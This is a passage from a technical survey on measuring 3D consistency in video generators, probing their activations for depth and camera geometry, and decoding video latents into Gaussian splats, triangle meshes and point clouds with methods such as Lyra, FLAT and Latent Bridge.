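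Asim, Wewer and colleagues (2025), in *MEt3R*, compare pairs of images without needing to know the camera positions. A reconstruction model called DUSt3R predicts a point map for each image in a shared coordinate frame. The program attaches image features from DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2, to these points and projects both sets into the same view. It then calculates the average similarity S of the features wherever the two projections overlap. Features are less sensitive than colours to changes in lighting. The score is

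MEt3R = 1 − ½ [S(I₁, I₂) + S(I₂, I₁)]

where I₁ and I₂ are the two images. It runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Real video scores slightly above zero because DUSt3R and the features are imperfect.

Asim and colleagues used the score to compare three video generators. Stable Video Diffusion did best, followed by Ruyi-Mini-7B and I2VGen-XL, but Stable Video Diffusion's videos also had less camera movement. A video with no camera movement could score almost perfectly without providing any evidence of 3D consistency. *VideoGPA* (2026), which trains video generators to be more consistent, excludes static videos from its evaluation.

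*WorldScore* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 3,000 test cases, each with a starting image, a text prompt and a camera path. To measure 3D consistency, it uses the program DROID-SLAM to estimate the depth of every pixel in each frame, then calculates the reprojection error, which is how far a point lands from its expected position in the next frame. The benchmark converts this error to a score on which higher is better (*WorldCache*, 2026). A separate score covers flickering and drifting textures.

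Dou and colleagues propose a measure, SGC, that tests more directly whether there is a single scene. In a rigid scene, the sofa, the rug and the wall should all imply the same camera movement. SGC estimates the camera position from each of several regions of the frame and measures how much the estimates disagree.

*RoboPhys-3D* (2026) uses several measures together. One tracks how many correct matches between frames remain as the frames get further apart, which can reveal slow drift that comparisons of neighbouring frames miss.

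### Recent scores and how far to trust them

*OneWorld* (2026) reports 3D consistency scores of 84.98 on WorldScore's indoor scenes and 78.21 on DL3DV, a collection of real scenes that the paper uses as an outdoor test. These scores are not percentages of correct geometry. They are for the paper's own model, which generates scenes in a 3D representation, so a generator that produces only frames may score lower.

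*Can These Views Be One Scene?* (Paul, Kaushik and Yuille, 2026) reports MEt3R scores for eight systems that create new views of a scene from a few photographs. Some of these systems build on video generators. The table shows the results on DL3DV with nine input photographs. The human ranking comes from eleven people who compared pairs of videos. The last column is a score based on COLMAP, a classical reconstruction program, and higher is better.

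| System | Human rank | MEt3R (lower is better) | COLMAP-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat | 1 | 0.298 | 0.288 |
| Long-LRM | 2 | 0.381 | 0.136 |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 3 | 0.270 | 0.056 |
| ViewCrafter | 4 | 0.318 | 0.036 |
| MVGenMaster | 5 | 0.286 | 0.035 |
| MVSplat360 | 6 | 0.341 | 0.027 |
| NVS-Solver | 7 | 0.307 | 0.018 |
| Difix3D+ | 8 | 0.356 | 0.019 |

MEt3R ranks Long-LRM last, although Long-LRM predicts a single set of Gaussian splats and renders all its views from it, so the views should be geometrically consistent. The rank correlation with the human judgements is 0.24 for MEt3R and 0.98 for the COLMAP-based score.

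COLMAP matches distinctive points between images and discards matches that don't fit a common camera geometry. It does better partly because it can't place a camera when too few matches remain. The score multiplies the share of pixels with usable depth by how well two depth estimates agree, then reduces the result if the cameras cover less than a full circle around the scene.

Learned reconstruction models produce geometry for any input. Paul and colleagues tested this with sets of images that share no scene, including photographs of unrelated places and random noise. DUSt3R, VGGT and two similar models, MASt3R and Fast3R, could still produce dense 3D structure from them. In one condition, about 89% of the image pairs combined different scenes and should have had no overlap, but DUSt3R reported zero overlap for only 26% of the pairs. MEt3R inherits this weakness. It gave inconsistent sets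 a worse score than consistent ones in only 23% of comparisons and rated noise as more consistent than real photographs.

COLMAP can fail on blank walls, shiny surfaces and repeating patterns, so a failed reconstruction doesn't prove that a generated room is inconsistent. A successful reconstruction is better evidence that the room is consistent, because COLMAP could reconstruct almost nothing from unrelated images and noise.

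### What a clean mesh can hide

Suppose a sofa in a generated video grows from 2.0 to 2.2 metres wide as the camera passes. No rigid sofa fits every frame, but a reconstruction model still outputs one. It may be 2.1 metres wide, or it may have two overlapping surfaces that a clean-up step later merges. The mesh then looks normal in Blender, but its width comes from how the software combined inconsistent frames.

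If no rigid scene fits the output, a clean rigid mesh made from it must contain corrections. These corrections may be small. A misfit of a pixel or two doesn't mean much, because even real video leaves some error. But the experiment with noise shows that a tool can also supply the entire shape, so a clean mesh is no evidence that the generator had a 3D scene.

A mesh can reproduce any single picture, whatever depths it uses, so a room with bent walls and extra lamps could account for the errors that Sarkar and colleagues describe. The picture may still rule out an ordinary room with flat walls, right angles and a single lamp. A converter that straightens the walls makes the room more useful in Blender but also removes the evidence of the mistake.

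To find the repairs, a user can render the mesh from each recovered camera position and compare each render with the original frame. If a sofa's armrest lines up in the first frame but is 10 pixels off in the last, either the camera estimate is wrong or the sofa changed. *VideoGPA* makes a similar comparison between reconstructed geometry and the original video. The comparison is less reliable with Gaussian splats because their colours can change with the viewing angle, which can hide errors in shape.

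### Whether the fault lies in the drawing

A generator might represent a room correctly and still draw it badly, for example by making a ceiling edge miss its vanishing point by a few pixels. Sarkar and colleagues cite work that found information about depth and surface direction inside generators, and suggest that the models can't fully turn this "understanding" into accurate pictures.

Chen and colleagues' depth probes can't settle this, because their labels came from the finished pictures and their maps are too coarse to show a slightly crooked ceiling edge.

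A better test would start with generated pictures whose errors have been measured. A readout trained on scenes with known geometry would then recover the room from the activations that produced each picture. If the recovered walls were straight where the drawn walls were not, the error would more likely have arisen in drawing the picture than in the generator's internal geometry. But the readout might have learned that walls are usually straight. Researchers could check this by feeding photographs with artificially bent walls through the generator. If the readout straightened those walls too, its results on generated pictures would not show that the generator had represented the walls as straight.

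Editing the generator's activations would give stronger evidence. If rotating a wall this way also moved its skirting board, ceiling edge and shadows, they would probably depend on a shared representation, even if the lines came out slightly wrong. If each had to be moved separately, that would favour the patchwork hypothesis. Passing real photographs through the VAE and measuring their vanishing points again would also help. If the vanishing points stayed the same, the decoder would be an unlikely source of the errors.

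The choice of readout also affects this evidence. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) argues that depth and multi-view consistency are indirect measures and may not be the best way to compare model families. It trains readouts to predict 3D properties directly from video models' features.

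## Measuring the 3D content of video generators' features

When a camera moves sideways through the living room, the armrest slides across the frame faster than the wall behind it. A network that removes noise from video can use this, because the distance to a patch helps predict its position in the next frame. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much 3D structure a readout can recover from the activations of several video generators. On videos of whole scenes, the best generator scored higher than Fast3R, a network built for 3D reconstruction.

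### From real footage to a point map

In the experiment, a program compresses each real video into a latent, adds a chosen amount of noise and runs the denoiser once with an empty text prompt. It records the activations of one layer without changing the denoiser's weights. Generators that animate a starting image also receive the video's first frame.

The readout takes the activations for four frames of the video, the first and three others, spaced at least five frames apart. It is a transformer with four blocks, each of which mixes information within each frame and then across the four frames. Three output heads predict a point map and a depth map for each frame, and the camera's position and orientation in each frame relative to the first. The point maps, which all use the first frame's coordinates, would be the most useful output in Blender.

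The labels come from VGGT, a reconstruction model that predicts the same three things from ordinary images. The readout's design is a smaller version of VGGT's. Huang and colleagues ran VGGT on every frame of each video, which gives better labels than four frames would. Training weights errors in the points, depths and cameras equally.

CO3Dv2 provides about 11,000 videos in which the camera circles an object, and DL3DV provides about 6,000 videos of large, cluttered scenes. A tenth of each set is reserved for testing. Before comparing two point maps, the program removes the overall scale and aligns them as closely as it can, so the errors have no units. For the camera score, a pair of frames is correct if both the rotation and the direction of movement are within a certain angle of the label. The score is the average share of correct pairs as that angle rises from 0° to 30°. If every pair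 were off by 15°, the score would be 0.5.

In the table, the point errors are multiplied by 10, as in the paper. V-JEPA is a video network that learns by predicting features and can't generate video. Aether is a version of CogVideoX with extra training on 3D tasks.

| Source of the activations | Objects: point error | Objects: depth error | Objects: camera score | Scenes: point error | Scenes: depth error | Scenes: camera score |
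|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one frame at a time | 0.559 | 0.209 | 0.508 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA | 0.439 | 0.214 | 0.619 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX | 0.485 | 0.231 | 0.569 | 1.748 | 0.608 | 0.486 |
| Aether | 0.501 | 0.249 | 0.571 | 1.566 | 0.574 | 0.527 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.391 | 0.196 | 0.643 | 1.306 | 0.445 | 0.607 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 0.284 | 0.151 | 0.736 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
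| Fast3R | 0.262 | 0.145 | 0.769 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |

Wan's point error on scenes is 24% lower than Fast3R's. Fast3R does slightly better on objects, but its training data included CO3D and not DL3DV. On a stricter camera score with a 5° cutoff, the two are nearly equal on scenes, at 0.136 for Wan and 0.134 for Fast3R, so neither set of activations gave very precise camera estimates.

The program trains a new readout on Fast3R's last layer instead of using Fast3R's own predictions, so the comparison doesn't test Fast3R as a user would run it. The result means that Wan's activations are a better starting point than Fast3R's for learning the geometry of DL3DV from a few thousand videos.

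DINOv2's depth error on scenes is lower than CogVideoX's or V-JEPA's, but it does much worse than either at placing points from different frames in one space. Huang and colleagues conclude that combining information over time is critical to a global understanding of 3D. That may be right, but the video networks also get more input. The DINOv2 readout gets four isolated frames, while a video generator's activations for those frames can also use the footage in between, where the small changes between neighbouring frames are much easier to follow than large jumps. Running the video generators on only the four frames would show how much of their advantage comes from the extra footage.

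### How much geometry the readout computes itself

This readout can do substantial computation of its own, whereas a linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the features. The readout has 1,024 channels, and if its blocks follow VGGT's design, they contain about 100 million weights, compared with at most 1,280 in a depth probe for Stable Diffusion.

A network of that size could work out depth by triangulation. In the earlier example, the lampshade moved from column 356 to column 331 when the camera moved 20 cm to the right. With a focal length of 500 pixels, its depth is

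Z = 500 × 0.2 / (356 − 331) = 4 metres

A video generator might do well on this test without representing any distances. Its activations would only have to indicate which patches in different frames show the same point, and the readout could learn to infer the rest, including the camera's movement. Tracking patches from frame to frame is useful for removing noise from video, so training might teach a generator to do it.

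The appendix reports a test with a readout half as wide, which has roughly a quarter of the weights. The four networks ranked in the same order, but Wan's point error on scenes rose by 25%, from 1.051 to 1.317, while Fast3R's rose by 12% and V-JEPA's by 8%. Wan's activations seem to need more processing, which would fit with Fast3R's already being closer to 3D positions.

However, a powerful readout can't make up for poor activations, at least with this amount of data. Huang and colleagues trained a full VGGT from scratch on the same videos, with DINO image features as input, and its point error on scenes was 2.751. (The released VGGT learned from far more 3D data.) Replacing the DINO features with Wan's frozen activations cut the error to 1.034, only slightly lower than Wan's error with the four-block readout. The Wan version typically beat the DINO version even when trained on less than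 10% of the videos. Wan's activations therefore make geometry much easier to learn than DINO's features do.

That something could still be good tracking between frames. Two simple controls would help narrow it down, but neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes them. One is a readout from the raw VAE latents. Chen and colleagues found little depth in Stable Diffusion's VAE with a linear probe, but a transformer might extract much more. The other is a readout from a copy of Wan with random weights, which would mix information between frames without any training.

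*Generation Models Know Space* (2026) argues that the clean latent isn't enough to bring out what a video generator has learned. Its method therefore adds noise to the latent and passes the denoiser's activations to a language model that handles images. The method is meant for scene understanding, so it doesn't replace a comparison of point maps from latents with point maps from activations.

The appendix also includes a matching test like the one by El Banani and colleagues. DINOv2 did well on it despite its poor point maps, while the video generators matched points less accurately than expected from their 3D scores. One explanation is that the added noise differs between frames and disturbs the activations. Another is that some activations follow local motion, which also changes from frame to frame. Either would make the test underestimate the video generators. The second explanation also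 fits the possibility that the readout triangulates.

### Measured depth instead of VGGT labels

A readout trained on VGGT's labels also learns VGGT's mistakes, just as the readout in the Stable Diffusion study learned those of MiDaS. This is less of a problem with real footage from many camera positions than it would be with generated video, but Wan's lead over Fast3R is still only in matching VGGT's labels, which may differ from the true geometry.

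In *Gen4U*, King, Mahendran and colleagues (2026) froze Veo 3, Google DeepMind's proprietary video generator, and trained a readout to predict depth from its features. The readout had about 23 million weights, and they trained and tested it on measured depth from ScanNet, a collection of indoor scans. The average error was 7.5% of the true depth, or about 30 cm for a wall 4 metres away. The best earlier result with a frozen video network was 8.4%. This result is good evidence that strong depth readouts from video generators don't depend on VGGT's labels, although the readout is large enough to compute some of the depth itself.

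The result for camera movement was less impressive. A second readout predicted how the camera had moved between the first and last frames of a clip, with an error of 1.10, about the same as DINOv2's 1.08. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, however, DINOv2 had very low camera scores. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the videos, readouts and error measures all differ, but they make it risky to claim that only a video network's activations reveal how a camera moved.

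King and colleagues acknowledge that using Veo 3, a proprietary model, limits how far others can reproduce the work. They repeated part of their analysis on the open model Wan 2.2, but ran the depth and camera tests only on Veo 3.

### The best layers and noise levels

Huang and colleagues tried three layers and four noise levels for each generator. The best results always came from a middle layer and an "early-but-not-first" timestep. By "early" they mean a timestep with little noise, which a generator reaches near the end of a run. They suggest that denoising is too easy to require useful features when there is hardly any noise, and that heavy noise hides the scene. They also suggest that the first layers haven't yet formed high-level features and that the last ones specialise in the colours of individual frames.

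The best layer and noise level for a readout vary by model and property. In Veo 3, depth was easiest to read about 80% of the way through the network at a noise level of 30%, and camera movement about 75% of the way through at a noise level of 60%. The best noise level also depends on the type of readout. When King and colleagues used readouts to classify the action in a video, a linear readout worked best at about 60% noise and one with attention at about 30%. They suggest that at lower noise the relevant information is scattered over more locations, so a readout has to select which locations to use.

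This is compatible with the finding that Stable Diffusion settles its depth layout early in a run, when the latent is still very noisy. A layout can be settled long before it is easiest to read, because the latent gains detail as the noise decreases, and a readout can then recover a more accurate shape. Activations should therefore be read late in the run to get an accurate mesh, but changes to the layout, such as moving a sofa, have to be made early.

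Model size has mixed effects. On a smaller set of object videos, Huang and colleagues found a point error (this time not multiplied by 10) of 0.0468 for the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan and 0.0360 for the 14-billion-parameter version. For CogVideoX, the error was slightly higher with 5 billion parameters (0.0590) than with 2 billion (0.0576). The larger Wan was also trained on additional high-quality footage, so its size may not be the reason for its lower error.

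Training a generator on 3D tasks doesn't always help either. Aether does better than CogVideoX on scenes but slightly worse on objects. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Aether's 3D training data, mostly large synthetic scenes from games and simulators. A developer who wants to import generated objects into Blender might therefore get worse results from a generator whose 3D training consisted of streets and landscapes.

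### Reading the camera's path with a linear probe

In *AC3D*, Bahmani, Skorokhodov and colleagues (2024) used a much simpler readout. They trained a text-to-video transformer with 11.5 billion parameters and 32 blocks, then gave it 1,000 real clips that were not in its training data. The clips came from RealEstate10K, a set of videos with known camera paths. Each has 49 frames, which the VAE compresses into 13 slices.

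For each of the 13 slices, the program reduces the activations at each location to 512 numbers. It keeps the 512 numbers from the centre of the frame and the 512 averages over the whole frame, for a total of 2 × 512 × 13 = 13,312 numbers per clip. Ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights, then predicts three rotation angles and three position coordinates for each of the 49 frames. Bahmani and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each block at each of eight noise levels, using 900 clips for training and 100 for testing.

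The probe's lowest errors were about 0.025 for rotation and 0.48 for translation. When the same generator made videos without any camera instructions, the cameras in those videos missed the intended paths by 0.188 in rotation and 0.591 in translation. The comparison is rough, because another program had to estimate the cameras in the generated videos, but it suggests that the probe is very good at rotation and much worse at translation.

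Turning the living-room camera by 5° shifts everything near the centre of the picture by about 44 pixels, whatever its distance. A network could detect that as flat motion. When the camera moves sideways, the shift depends on depth, so recovering the distance it travelled requires some information about the scene. The weaker result, for sideways movement, would therefore be more informative about 3D structure.

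The probes worked best on blocks 13 to 21. Bahmani and colleagues infer that the early blocks compute the camera's path and the later ones use it. To apply this idea, they trained extra layers that feed a requested camera path into the generator, and compared feeding it into only the first 8 blocks with feeding it into all 32. The camera followed the path equally well either way, but the videos looked better with only the first 8. This result is consistent with their inference, but it doesn't show that the later blocks use the information the probes read, because the experiment never changed that information.

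They also found that after the first 10% of a video's denoising, slow movement across the frame, which comes largely from the camera, had reached about 84% of its final strength. The camera's path thus seems to be fixed even earlier than the depth layout in Stable Diffusion, although the two studies measured different things in different models.

Bahmani and colleagues caution that they probed only one generator and one collection of videos. The test clips were also similar to the training clips. In the stricter test by Ding, linear readouts from seven of the eight models still worked on unfamiliar camera positions. But those models received single images, so we can't infer whether a camera-path probe would do as well on unfamiliar movements.

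### The claim that geometry is missing

By contrast, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry Forcing*, concluded that models trained only on raw video often fail to learn meaningful geometric structure. They froze the Diffusion Forcing Transformer (DFoT), a video generator that follows a given camera path, and trained a depth readout on its activations with labels from VGGT. The resulting 3D reconstruction looked poor.

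The evidence for such a general claim is weak. The paper tests one generator and shows the result only as a picture, without a depth error. The readout was trained for only 2,500 steps with a batch size of 4, so a longer run might have recovered more 3D content. The picture also compares DFoT with an improved version whose activations went through VGGT's own depth head. That head was already trained to predict depth, and the improved generator was trained to imitate the activations that head takes as input. The better reconstruction is therefore due in large part to VGGT.

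To improve the generator, Wu and colleagues added two terms to its training. The main one is

L = −average of cos(y, f(h))

where h stands for the generator's activations, y for VGGT's activations on the same video, and f for a small network that converts one format to the other. Minimising L makes the converted activations point in the same direction as VGGT's. The second term helps to preserve their magnitude. Once training is over, the generator runs without VGGT.

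The extra training clearly improved the videos. In a user study, the score for object consistency rose from 2.73 to 4.44 on a scale from 1 to 5. The reprojection error, a measure WorldScore also uses, fell from 0.3575 to 0.3337. But imitating DINOv2, which learned from single images, produced the same reprojection error and a consistency score of 3.55. A lack of 3D structure may therefore have been only part of the problem.

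Wu and colleagues also tried their method on the small version of Wan2.1. They reported slight gains in appearance and smoothness but reported no measure of geometry, so it is unclear whether Wan was missing the structure that DFoT seemed to lack.

### Whether the findings conflict

| Study | Generator | What the readout predicts | Readout | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Wan2.1-14B and others | Points, depth and cameras | Four-block transformer with three heads | VGGT |
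| King and colleagues | Veo 3 | Depth, and camera movement across a clip | Depth decoder, and one attention block | ScanNet |
| Bahmani and colleagues | Their own, 11.5 billion parameters | Camera path | Linear | RealEstate10K |
| Wu and colleagues | DFoT | Depth | Depth decoder with short training | VGGT |

The observations are compatible. DFoT's features may contain little readable depth, just as CogVideoX's activations gave worse depth on scenes than DINOv2's. But the results for Wan, Open-Sora and Veo 3 count against the broader claim that generators trained on video without 3D labels tend not to learn useful geometry. Applying the readout by Huang and colleagues to DFoT, with the same videos and the same amount of training, would show how much of the disagreement is due to differences between the generators.

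The strong results are also compatible with the errors in generated videos. Huang, King, Bahmani and their colleagues all took their readouts from real footage, where the views are consistent because they show a real room. The denoiser only has to preserve that consistency in its activations, whereas to generate a video it has to produce a consistent room from noise. Wan could therefore yield an accurate point map of a filmed sofa and still generate a sofa that grows as the camera passes.

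Researchers could apply the same readout while Wan generates a video, then compare the point map with the finished frames. Agreement would show that the readout also works on generated scenes, but they would still need an intervention to show that the generator uses the geometry. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, although the paper concerns physical plausibility rather than geometry. The procedure disturbs one block at a time throughout generation, then measures how a probe's rating of the video differs from its rating of an undisturbed video generated from the same starting noise. Replacing that rating with a measure of 3D consistency could identify the blocks that the output's geometry depends on.

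Even accurate depth may need further work before it is useful in Blender. *VG3R* (2026) argues that a video generator already captures the depth and camera motion in a clip, but not in the form that reconstruction requires. The method it builds on produces inverse depth normalised over the clip, so the true offset is unknown and flat walls can come out at the wrong angle. *VG3R* combines activations from the whole video to predict a single correction for all frames.

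## Decoding video latents into splats, triangles and point clouds: Lyra, FLAT and Latent Bridge

The usual way to get a 3D model from a generated clip is to decode the final latent into frames and run a reconstruction program on them. Three teams have trained networks that convert the latent directly into 3D geometry. *Lyra* (Bahmani, Shen and colleagues, 2025) produces Gaussian splats, *FLAT* (Kupyn, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) produces triangles, and *Latent Bridge* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) produces depth maps and camera parameters, which together give a point cloud.

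For the generated living room, a video generator would first make a clip in which the camera moves through the room. Each method's network would then read the clip's latent, not the denoiser's activations, so it would recover the geometry that the clip shows.

### How Lyra trains a splat decoder on generated video

Bahmani and colleagues wanted to train a splat decoder without footage of real places from many angles. They used self-distillation, in which a model's own output trains a new part of the same system. Language models wrote prompts, and an image generator made 59,031 pictures from them. GEN3C, a video generator that follows a given camera path, then made six 121-frame clips from each picture, for a total of 354,186. In these clips the camera moves left, right, up, forwards, backwards or around the scene.

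Each clip's latent goes to two decoders. The ordinary decoder, the teacher, produces frames. The splat decoder, the student, takes the latents of up to six clips of the same scene and produces one set of splats. A renderer draws the splats from the clips' camera positions, and training adjusts the student until the renderings match the teacher's frames. The generator and the VAE stay frozen. After training, the system no longer needs the ordinary decoder.

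The student also receives the camera path, as a ray from the camera through each pixel, so it doesn't have to infer where the camera was. It describes each splat with 14 numbers: three for position, three for size, four for rotation, one for opacity and three for colour. Six clips at 1280 × 704 pixels contain about 654 million pixels. The student produces one splat for each 8 × 8 block, about 10 million in all, and keeps the 20% with the highest opacity, which leaves 2,044,416 splats in the finished scene.

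The decoder can process this much video because it works from latents. It ran out of memory when Bahmani and colleagues tried it on pixels, and BTimer, an existing pixel-based method, could process only 12 of the 726 frames.

Training minimises

L = colour error + 0.5 · LPIPS + 0.05 · depth error + 0.1 · opacity

The colour error is the mean squared difference between pixels. LPIPS compares the two images through the features of an image-recognition network, which makes it more tolerant of small shifts. The opacity term pushes unneeded splats towards transparency. The depth term uses depth estimates that ViPE, an outside program, makes from the teacher's frames. Bahmani and colleagues added this term because a decoder trained only on images often produced flattened scenes.

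### What the image scores miss

The main score for these systems is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, which measures how closely a rendering matches a reference image:

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(mean squared error)

with brightness running from 0 to 1. Lyra scored 21.79 on the real videos of RealEstate10K, slightly ahead of the 21.54 reported for Bolt3D, an earlier system. A score of 21.79 corresponds to a typical error of about 8% of the brightness range. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the generator has to invent whatever the first frame doesn't show. If it puts a bookcase where the real room has a door, the score falls even if the bookcase has a perfect shape.

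Bahmani and colleagues also tested variants of Lyra on scenes from new prompts.

| Version | PSNR |
|---|---|
| Full method | 24.77 |
| Generated and real training videos | 24.74 |
| No depth term | 24.31 |
| Real training videos only | 19.08 |
| Each clip decoded separately, then combined | 17.73 |

This test used GEN3C's own videos as reference images, which favors a decoder trained on GEN3C's videos. The low score from training on real videos is therefore only partial evidence that real footage lacks variety.

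Leaving out the depth term flattens the scene, but the typical error rises only from 5.8% to 6.1% of the brightness range. As with the single-picture mesh, views near the original camera hardly reveal wrong depths, so PSNR is a poor guide to whether the living room would keep its shape in Blender.

Decoding the clips separately gives the worst result, presumably because GEN3C makes six clips, which can differ in the parts of the room that the first picture hides. A decoder that reads all six can produce one version of those parts. The splats' consistency then comes partly from the decoder, and doesn't show that the generator represented a single room. Bahmani and colleagues say that the generator limits the scale and consistency of their scenes.

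The teacher also uses geometry from outside the video generator. Before making a clip, GEN3C estimates the depth of the starting picture with MoGe, one of the depth networks described earlier. It then unprojects the picture into a coloured point cloud and renders the points along the camera path. The generator uses these renderings as a guide and fills the gaps. In the living-room clip, the front of the sofa would therefore follow MoGe's depth estimate, while the generator would have to fill in its side.

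The gaps are hard to find because points on the far wall can show through where the side of the sofa should be. Bahmani and colleagues solved this by joining neighbouring points into a mesh, even across outlines. The mesh includes the same false sheet between the armrest and the wall that a Blender user would delete, but here the sheet is useful because it marks the region the sofa might occupy. The program treats anything behind the sheet as unknown, and the generator fills it in.

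### Why triangles are harder to train than splats

FLAT starts from one picture and a camera path. From these, Uni3C, a video generator built on Wan2.1, produces the latent of a clip with 49 to 81 frames of 768 × 432 pixels. A modified copy of Wan's pixel decoder then converts the latent into triangles. Kupyn and colleagues kept the decoder's main layers, which already handle edges and textures, added the camera rays as an input, and replaced the output layers so that the network predicts one triangle for each 2 × 2 block of pixels. For 49 frames, that makes about four million triangles before the program removes the more transparent ones. The decoder has 73 million parameters and takes about a third of a second.

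A splat usually has some thickness, so it covers some pixels from any direction. A triangle has no thickness, so when tilted by 85° it covers only 9% of the area it covers when facing the camera, and at 90° it disappears. Changing the position or colour of an invisible triangle doesn't change the rendering, so the gradient is zero and training can't correct it. Early in training the predicted orientations are poor, so many triangles can disappear this way. A triangle can also collapse into a line if its three corners line up.

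To keep triangles visible, Kupyn and colleagues describe each one relative to the ray through its block of pixels. The network predicts the triangle's distance along the ray, its tilt in two directions and its rotation around the ray. If all three angles are zero, the triangle faces the camera. When the network predicted orientations in world coordinates instead, training failed, with a PSNR below 10.

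To prevent a collapse, the program starts from an equilateral triangle and moves each corner (x, y) to

(L₀₀x, L₁₀x + L₁₁y)

This multiplies the area by L₀₀L₁₁, and the program forces both factors to be positive. With L₀₀ = 2 and L₁₁ = 0.5, for example, the triangle becomes twice as wide and half as high, so its area stays the same. L₁₀ slants it. Predicting the three corners freely lowered the PSNR on RealEstate10K from 21.45 to 20.09.

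Sharp edges cause another problem. If a pixel counts as either inside or outside a triangle, moving an edge slightly usually changes nothing, so the gradient is again zero. FLAT gives each pixel a soft coverage value instead:

coverage = (r₁r₂r₃)^σ, with rᵢ = uᵢ + ε, limited to the range 0 to 1

Here uᵢ is the pixel's distance from edge i, divided by the radius of the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, and is negative outside the edge. The small constant ε lets a pixel just beyond the edge still influence the triangle, and σ sets the sharpness.

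Suppose the three distances are 0.35, 0.75 and 1.9, with ε = 0.05 and σ = 1. The factors are 0.4, 0.8 and 1, so the coverage is 0.32. Moving either of the two nearer edges would change the coverage, and those two edges together include all three corners. An earlier formula for triangle splatting used only the nearest edge, so the error at a pixel could help correct only two corners. Going back to that formula lowered the PSNR to 20.65.

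### How accurate FLAT's surfaces are

Like Lyra's training, FLAT's compares renderings with video frames. It also compares depth with estimates from MapAnything and surface direction with estimates from NormalCrafter, both outside networks. The training videos include real footage and clips generated by Uni3C, so the decoder learns to handle the generator's typical errors.

Kupyn and colleagues trained versions of the decoder for three output formats. The table also includes Lyra's reported scores. The last column measures how closely surface directions match those from Metric3D-v2, a network that wasn't used in training. Scores are averaged over both datasets, and 1 is a perfect match.

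| Output | PSNR, RealEstate10K | PSNR, DL3DV | Surface direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splats (FLAT's decoder) | 22.39 | 20.71 | 0.116 |
| Flat Gaussian discs (FLAT's decoder) | 22.03 | 20.44 | 0.587 |
| Triangles (FLAT's decoder) | 21.45 | 20.04 | 0.853 |
| Splats (Lyra) | 21.79 | 20.09 | – |

The ranking by image quality is the reverse of the ranking by surface accuracy. Splats give the best pictures, but the surface directions computed from them are close to random. Triangles score 0.853, measured as the cosine of the error angle, which would mean an error of about 31° if the error were the same everywhere. That is much better than splats, but not accurate enough to trust the angle between two walls.

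The triangles were trained on NormalCrafter's estimates of surface direction, but the discs were not. Training became unstable when Kupyn and colleagues tried those estimates on the discs, so they used a weaker rule that only requires the discs to agree with their own depth. Some of the triangles' lead therefore comes from NormalCrafter. The ability to learn from such estimates is a real advantage of triangles, but it isn't evidence that the latent contained precise surface directions.

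### From soft triangles to an opaque mesh

The decoder produces partly transparent triangles with soft edges and no shared corners, but an ordinary graphics engine is designed for solid triangles with shared corners. FLAT converts the triangles gradually, because making them all opaque at once would expose errors that blending several faint layers had averaged out.

The program first adjusts the triangles' depths, shapes, colours and opacities to make the renderings match the generated frames more closely. For the next 50 iterations, it pushes each opacity towards 0 or 1 and deletes triangles that contribute little. It then makes the remaining triangles almost fully opaque, adds triangles near boundaries, merges pairs of boundary corners that are each other's nearest neighbours, and removes loose fragments. Merging changes the shape a little, so a final stage moves corners and corrects colours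 until the renderings match the frames again.

This refinement needs frames for comparison, so the last step uses pixels again. The resulting opaque mesh scores well on PSNR, the usual measure, reaching 21.23 on RealEstate10K with about half a million vertices. A standard method for turning splats into a mesh reached only 14.18 with four million, and one for flat discs reached 15.89 with five million. The comparison gives FLAT an advantage, because its conversion includes a repair stage that fits the mesh to the frames. PSNR falls only slightly between the soft triangles and the mesh, but LPIPS, which measures difference from the reference images, rises from 0.245 to 0.388.

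Kupyn and colleagues checked how the triangles connect. Only 0.02% had no area, none was isolated, and each touched 3.1 others on average. But the mesh has gaps, and 10.6% of its edges belonged to more than two triangles, often where the network had used intersecting sheets to imitate a translucent boundary. In the living room, the wall might look solid, but cutting a window into it could leave stray triangles inside the opening.

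FLAT still fails mainly on thin objects, reflections, translucent surfaces and fine detail, so it might reconstruct the lamp's cord or a glass table top badly. It also works from only one generated camera path and can get hidden areas wrong.

### From Wan's latent to the tokens VGGT-Ω expects

Latent Bridge connects Wan2.1's latent to VGGT-Ω, a 2026 successor to the reconstruction model VGGT, rather than learning to produce 3D itself. VGGT-Ω normally starts with an image encoder that turns each frame into a grid of tokens, each a list of 1,024 numbers describing one patch. An aggregator then compares tokens across frames, and two output heads predict the cameras and depth maps. The bridge replaces the image encoder, while the aggregator and output heads stay frozen.

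The latent for 49 frames of 560 × 560 pixels has 13 time slices, each with a 70 × 70 grid of locations and 16 numbers per location. VGGT-Ω takes 49 frames with 35 × 35 = 1,225 tokens each. The bridge therefore has to make the grid coarser, increase the number of time slices and use more numbers per location.

| Step | Shape |
|---|---|
| Wan2.1 latent | 13 × 70 × 70 × 16 |
| Stack each 2 × 2 block of locations | 13 × 35 × 35 × 64 |
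| Expand the time slices into frames, with 512 channels | 49 × 35 × 35 × 512 |
| Mix information across space and time | 49 × 35 × 35 × 512 |
| Produce VGGT-Ω tokens | 49 × 1,225 × 1,024 |

Stacking keeps all the numbers, whereas averaging each block would lose detail. The expansion reverses the VAE's compression of time, turning 13 slices into 1 + 4 × 12 = 49 frames. The network computes four different versions of each slice after the first and labels them with their positions in time. In the mixing step, small filters combine neighbouring locations, and attention connects the same location across all frames.

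The latent holds about one million numbers and the tokens about 61 million. The bridge converts the compressed information into a form that VGGT-Ω can use, but it can't add information about this particular room.

Training needs only videos. A frozen VAE encodes each real video for the bridge, while VGGT-Ω's image encoder processes the original frames to give the target tokens Y. The bridge adjusts its output Ŷ to reduce

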